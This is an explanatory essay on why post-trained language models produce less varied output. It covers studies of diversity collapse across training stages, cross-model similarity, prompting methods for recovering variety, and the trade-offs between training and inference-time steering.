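*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related explanation called typicality bias, in which annotators systematically prefer text that seems familiar. If familiarity adds c ln p(x) to the reward, the formula for the optimum multiplies p(x) by an extra factor of p(x) to the power c/b, giving p(x) to the power 1 + c/b. This is whole-text sharpening, so the more familiar of two equally good texts would gain probability relative to the other.

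Preference training is only part of the cause, however. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through every stage of its post-training. For 15 kinds of task, they generated 16 answers to each prompt and measured how different the answers were in meaning, using the distances between vectors that represent them. One line of models, Think, learns to reason at length before answering, while the other, Instruct, answers directly. The changes, as percentages of the base model's variety, were:

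| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference tuning | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

The Think model lost most of its variety while learning to imitate chosen text, before any preference training. Karouzos and colleagues think this happened because its examples came from only two other language models. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and regained some variety when trained on examples from more sources. A third group of models, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, kept 93% of the base model's variety. The Think and Instruct lines differ in several ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the data. The researchers also sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, which reduced the base model's variety below its natural level.

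The post-trained models lost variety in meaning more than in wording. Their vocabulary was at least as varied as before, but they used it to express much the same content. A reader who saw two of their answers might not notice the similarity at once.

### Similarity between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model, using temperature 1 and nucleus sampling, and compared the answers using vectors whose similarity is close to 1 when texts have nearly the same meaning. In 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Switching to another model may therefore bring less variety than a user would expect.

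A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs concern different subjects. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original data, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a decoding rule meant to increase variety. The original answers were therefore more alike than answers with different ideas, but by much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

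Their own experiment also found a strong concentration, with 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time from 15 recent models comparing it to a river. But people have made this comparison since antiquity, and neither group has measured how often people would make it when given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from people in a small pilot, but discarded them because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. Without reliable human answers, it is unclear whether the preference for rivers comes from post-training or from faithful imitation of human writing.

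### Lost variety and removed errors

A model that makes fewer mistakes will produce less varied output, because there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. Suppose a base model gives ten different answers to a problem and only three are correct, while the post-trained model gives ten correct answers that use four different methods. The number of distinct answers has fallen from ten to four, but the number of usable methods has risen from three to four.

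*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of work on variety, describes a 2025 study by Shypula and colleagues in which models trained on preferences wrote programs with less varied wording and structure than base models did. But when the researchers counted only valid programs, the preference-trained models' programs did a greater variety of things, mainly because those models wrote more valid programs.

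To estimate how much of the loss in variety came from removing errors, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only. On a set of short programming problems, 38% of the loss remained, so most of it came from removing errors. On a set of instructions with requirements that a program can check, 83.4% remained, so most of the loss came from correct answers becoming less varied.

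Stories have no correct answer. The Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the base model's variety on story prompts, yet a language model judge chose their stories in more than 97% of comparisons. This helps a person who wants one good story but may not help someone who wants a hundred different ones.

### Recovering variety with prompts

The formula for the optimum suggests that the original distribution is recoverable in principle, but users can't recover it in practice. If the reward is finite, every text keeps some probability, and weighting the trained model's texts by exp(−r(x)/b) would restore p(x) exactly. But users have neither r nor b, and some texts may have become too rare to appear in a sample of realistic size. Users have to try to widen the distribution with a prompt instead.

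Verbalized Sampling, a recent method, asks the model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, and then draws one according to those probabilities. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, this avoids the collapse onto the most typical answer. But much of the benefit may come from asking for many answers at once. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage with GPT-4o and 92.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 77.6% and 89.3%.

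Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of a request for a metaphor, on 12 topics and 15 models. One told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to avoid whatever most language models would write. The answers were considerably more spread out when measured by their vectors. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, and about twice as many answers could not be classified.

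Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at inference time alone cannot restore the lost variety. They base this on finding that the Think models' final answers were no more varied when the reasoning before them was suppressed. That result rules out the reasoning step as the cause of the loss. But they did not try prompts that ask for variety, so the rewording results do not contradict their measurements.

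Even a prompt that increases variety does not restore the base distribution. If half of human writers' metaphors for time compare it to a river, a model told to avoid clichés will use that comparison too rarely. Its output may be more useful to a poet, but it is not a better imitation of human writing. A user who wants the original distribution is better off with the base model, if its developer has published it.

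### Training compared with steering

Most of the work of further training is done before anyone uses the model. Ziegler and colleagues generated two million continuations for each training run. At the speeds Krause and colleagues measured, that takes about as long as generating 38,000 continuations with PPLM, not counting weight updates or labelling. After training, generating a text takes no longer than it did before. Training is therefore more attractive than steering when many users want an attribute in many texts, but less so when a few users want it occasionally. With faster steering methods such as GeDi, the trained model must generate many more texts before training saves time overall.

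Steering is easier to undo or adjust than further training. A program can switch steering off or change its strength for each text, while training fixes one strength, set by b and the length of training. A developer who kept the old weights can return to them, but a user with access only to the trained model cannot. Someone with both sets of weights can also choose a strength between the two models. Multiplying p(x) to the power 1 − t by p_r(x) to the power t, then rescaling, gives p(x) exp(t·r(x)/b) / Z, with a new constant Z. This is the original model at t = 0 and the trained one at t = 1. Combining the models token by token, as Dekoninck and colleagues do, only approximates this formula for whole texts.

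The evidence on reliability is mixed. Labellers strongly preferred the preference-trained GPT-2 to the original, but in tests by Dathathri and colleagues, a GPT-2 trained for positive sentiment did much worse than PPLM. This may be because the model had learned to continue passages from books, while the tests used short openings such as "Once upon a time". The comparison dates from 2019, so it is weak evidence about current methods of either kind. In a product with many users, a trained model has the advantage of not depending on a separate program to work correctly at every token.

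Mistakes in training affect everything the model writes. During one of the runs by Ziegler and colleagues, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty. The labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to produce nothing else, whatever the opening. Its language remained fluent because the penalty still kept it close to natural text. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only after training had finished. The same error in a steering program would also have spoiled its output, but correcting the sign alone would have fixed it.

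The two approaches also differ in who can use them. Schaeffer and colleagues describe changes at inference time as cheap, quick and open to anyone, and changes in training as slow, expensive and open only to developers. This is fair for models that companies offer only as a service. Even then, users can usually change only the prompt and a few settings, because most steering methods need the weights or the next-token probabilities. When the weights are published, outsiders can make both kinds of change, as Khalifa and colleagues did with GPT-2.

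When a company trains a model on preferences, the people who supply the judgements also gain some control over its output. Korbak and colleagues noted in 2022 that most studies of this kind had recruited workers only from the United States, or only from the United States and Southeast Asia. Any taste those workers share, such as for happy endings or familiar metaphors, becomes part of the reward and then of the model's ordinary output. Jiang and colleagues still want developers to preserve variety during training, so that users get it by default without having to choose a decoding method. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a provider can also provide variety without any effort from users, by adding instructions to their prompts.
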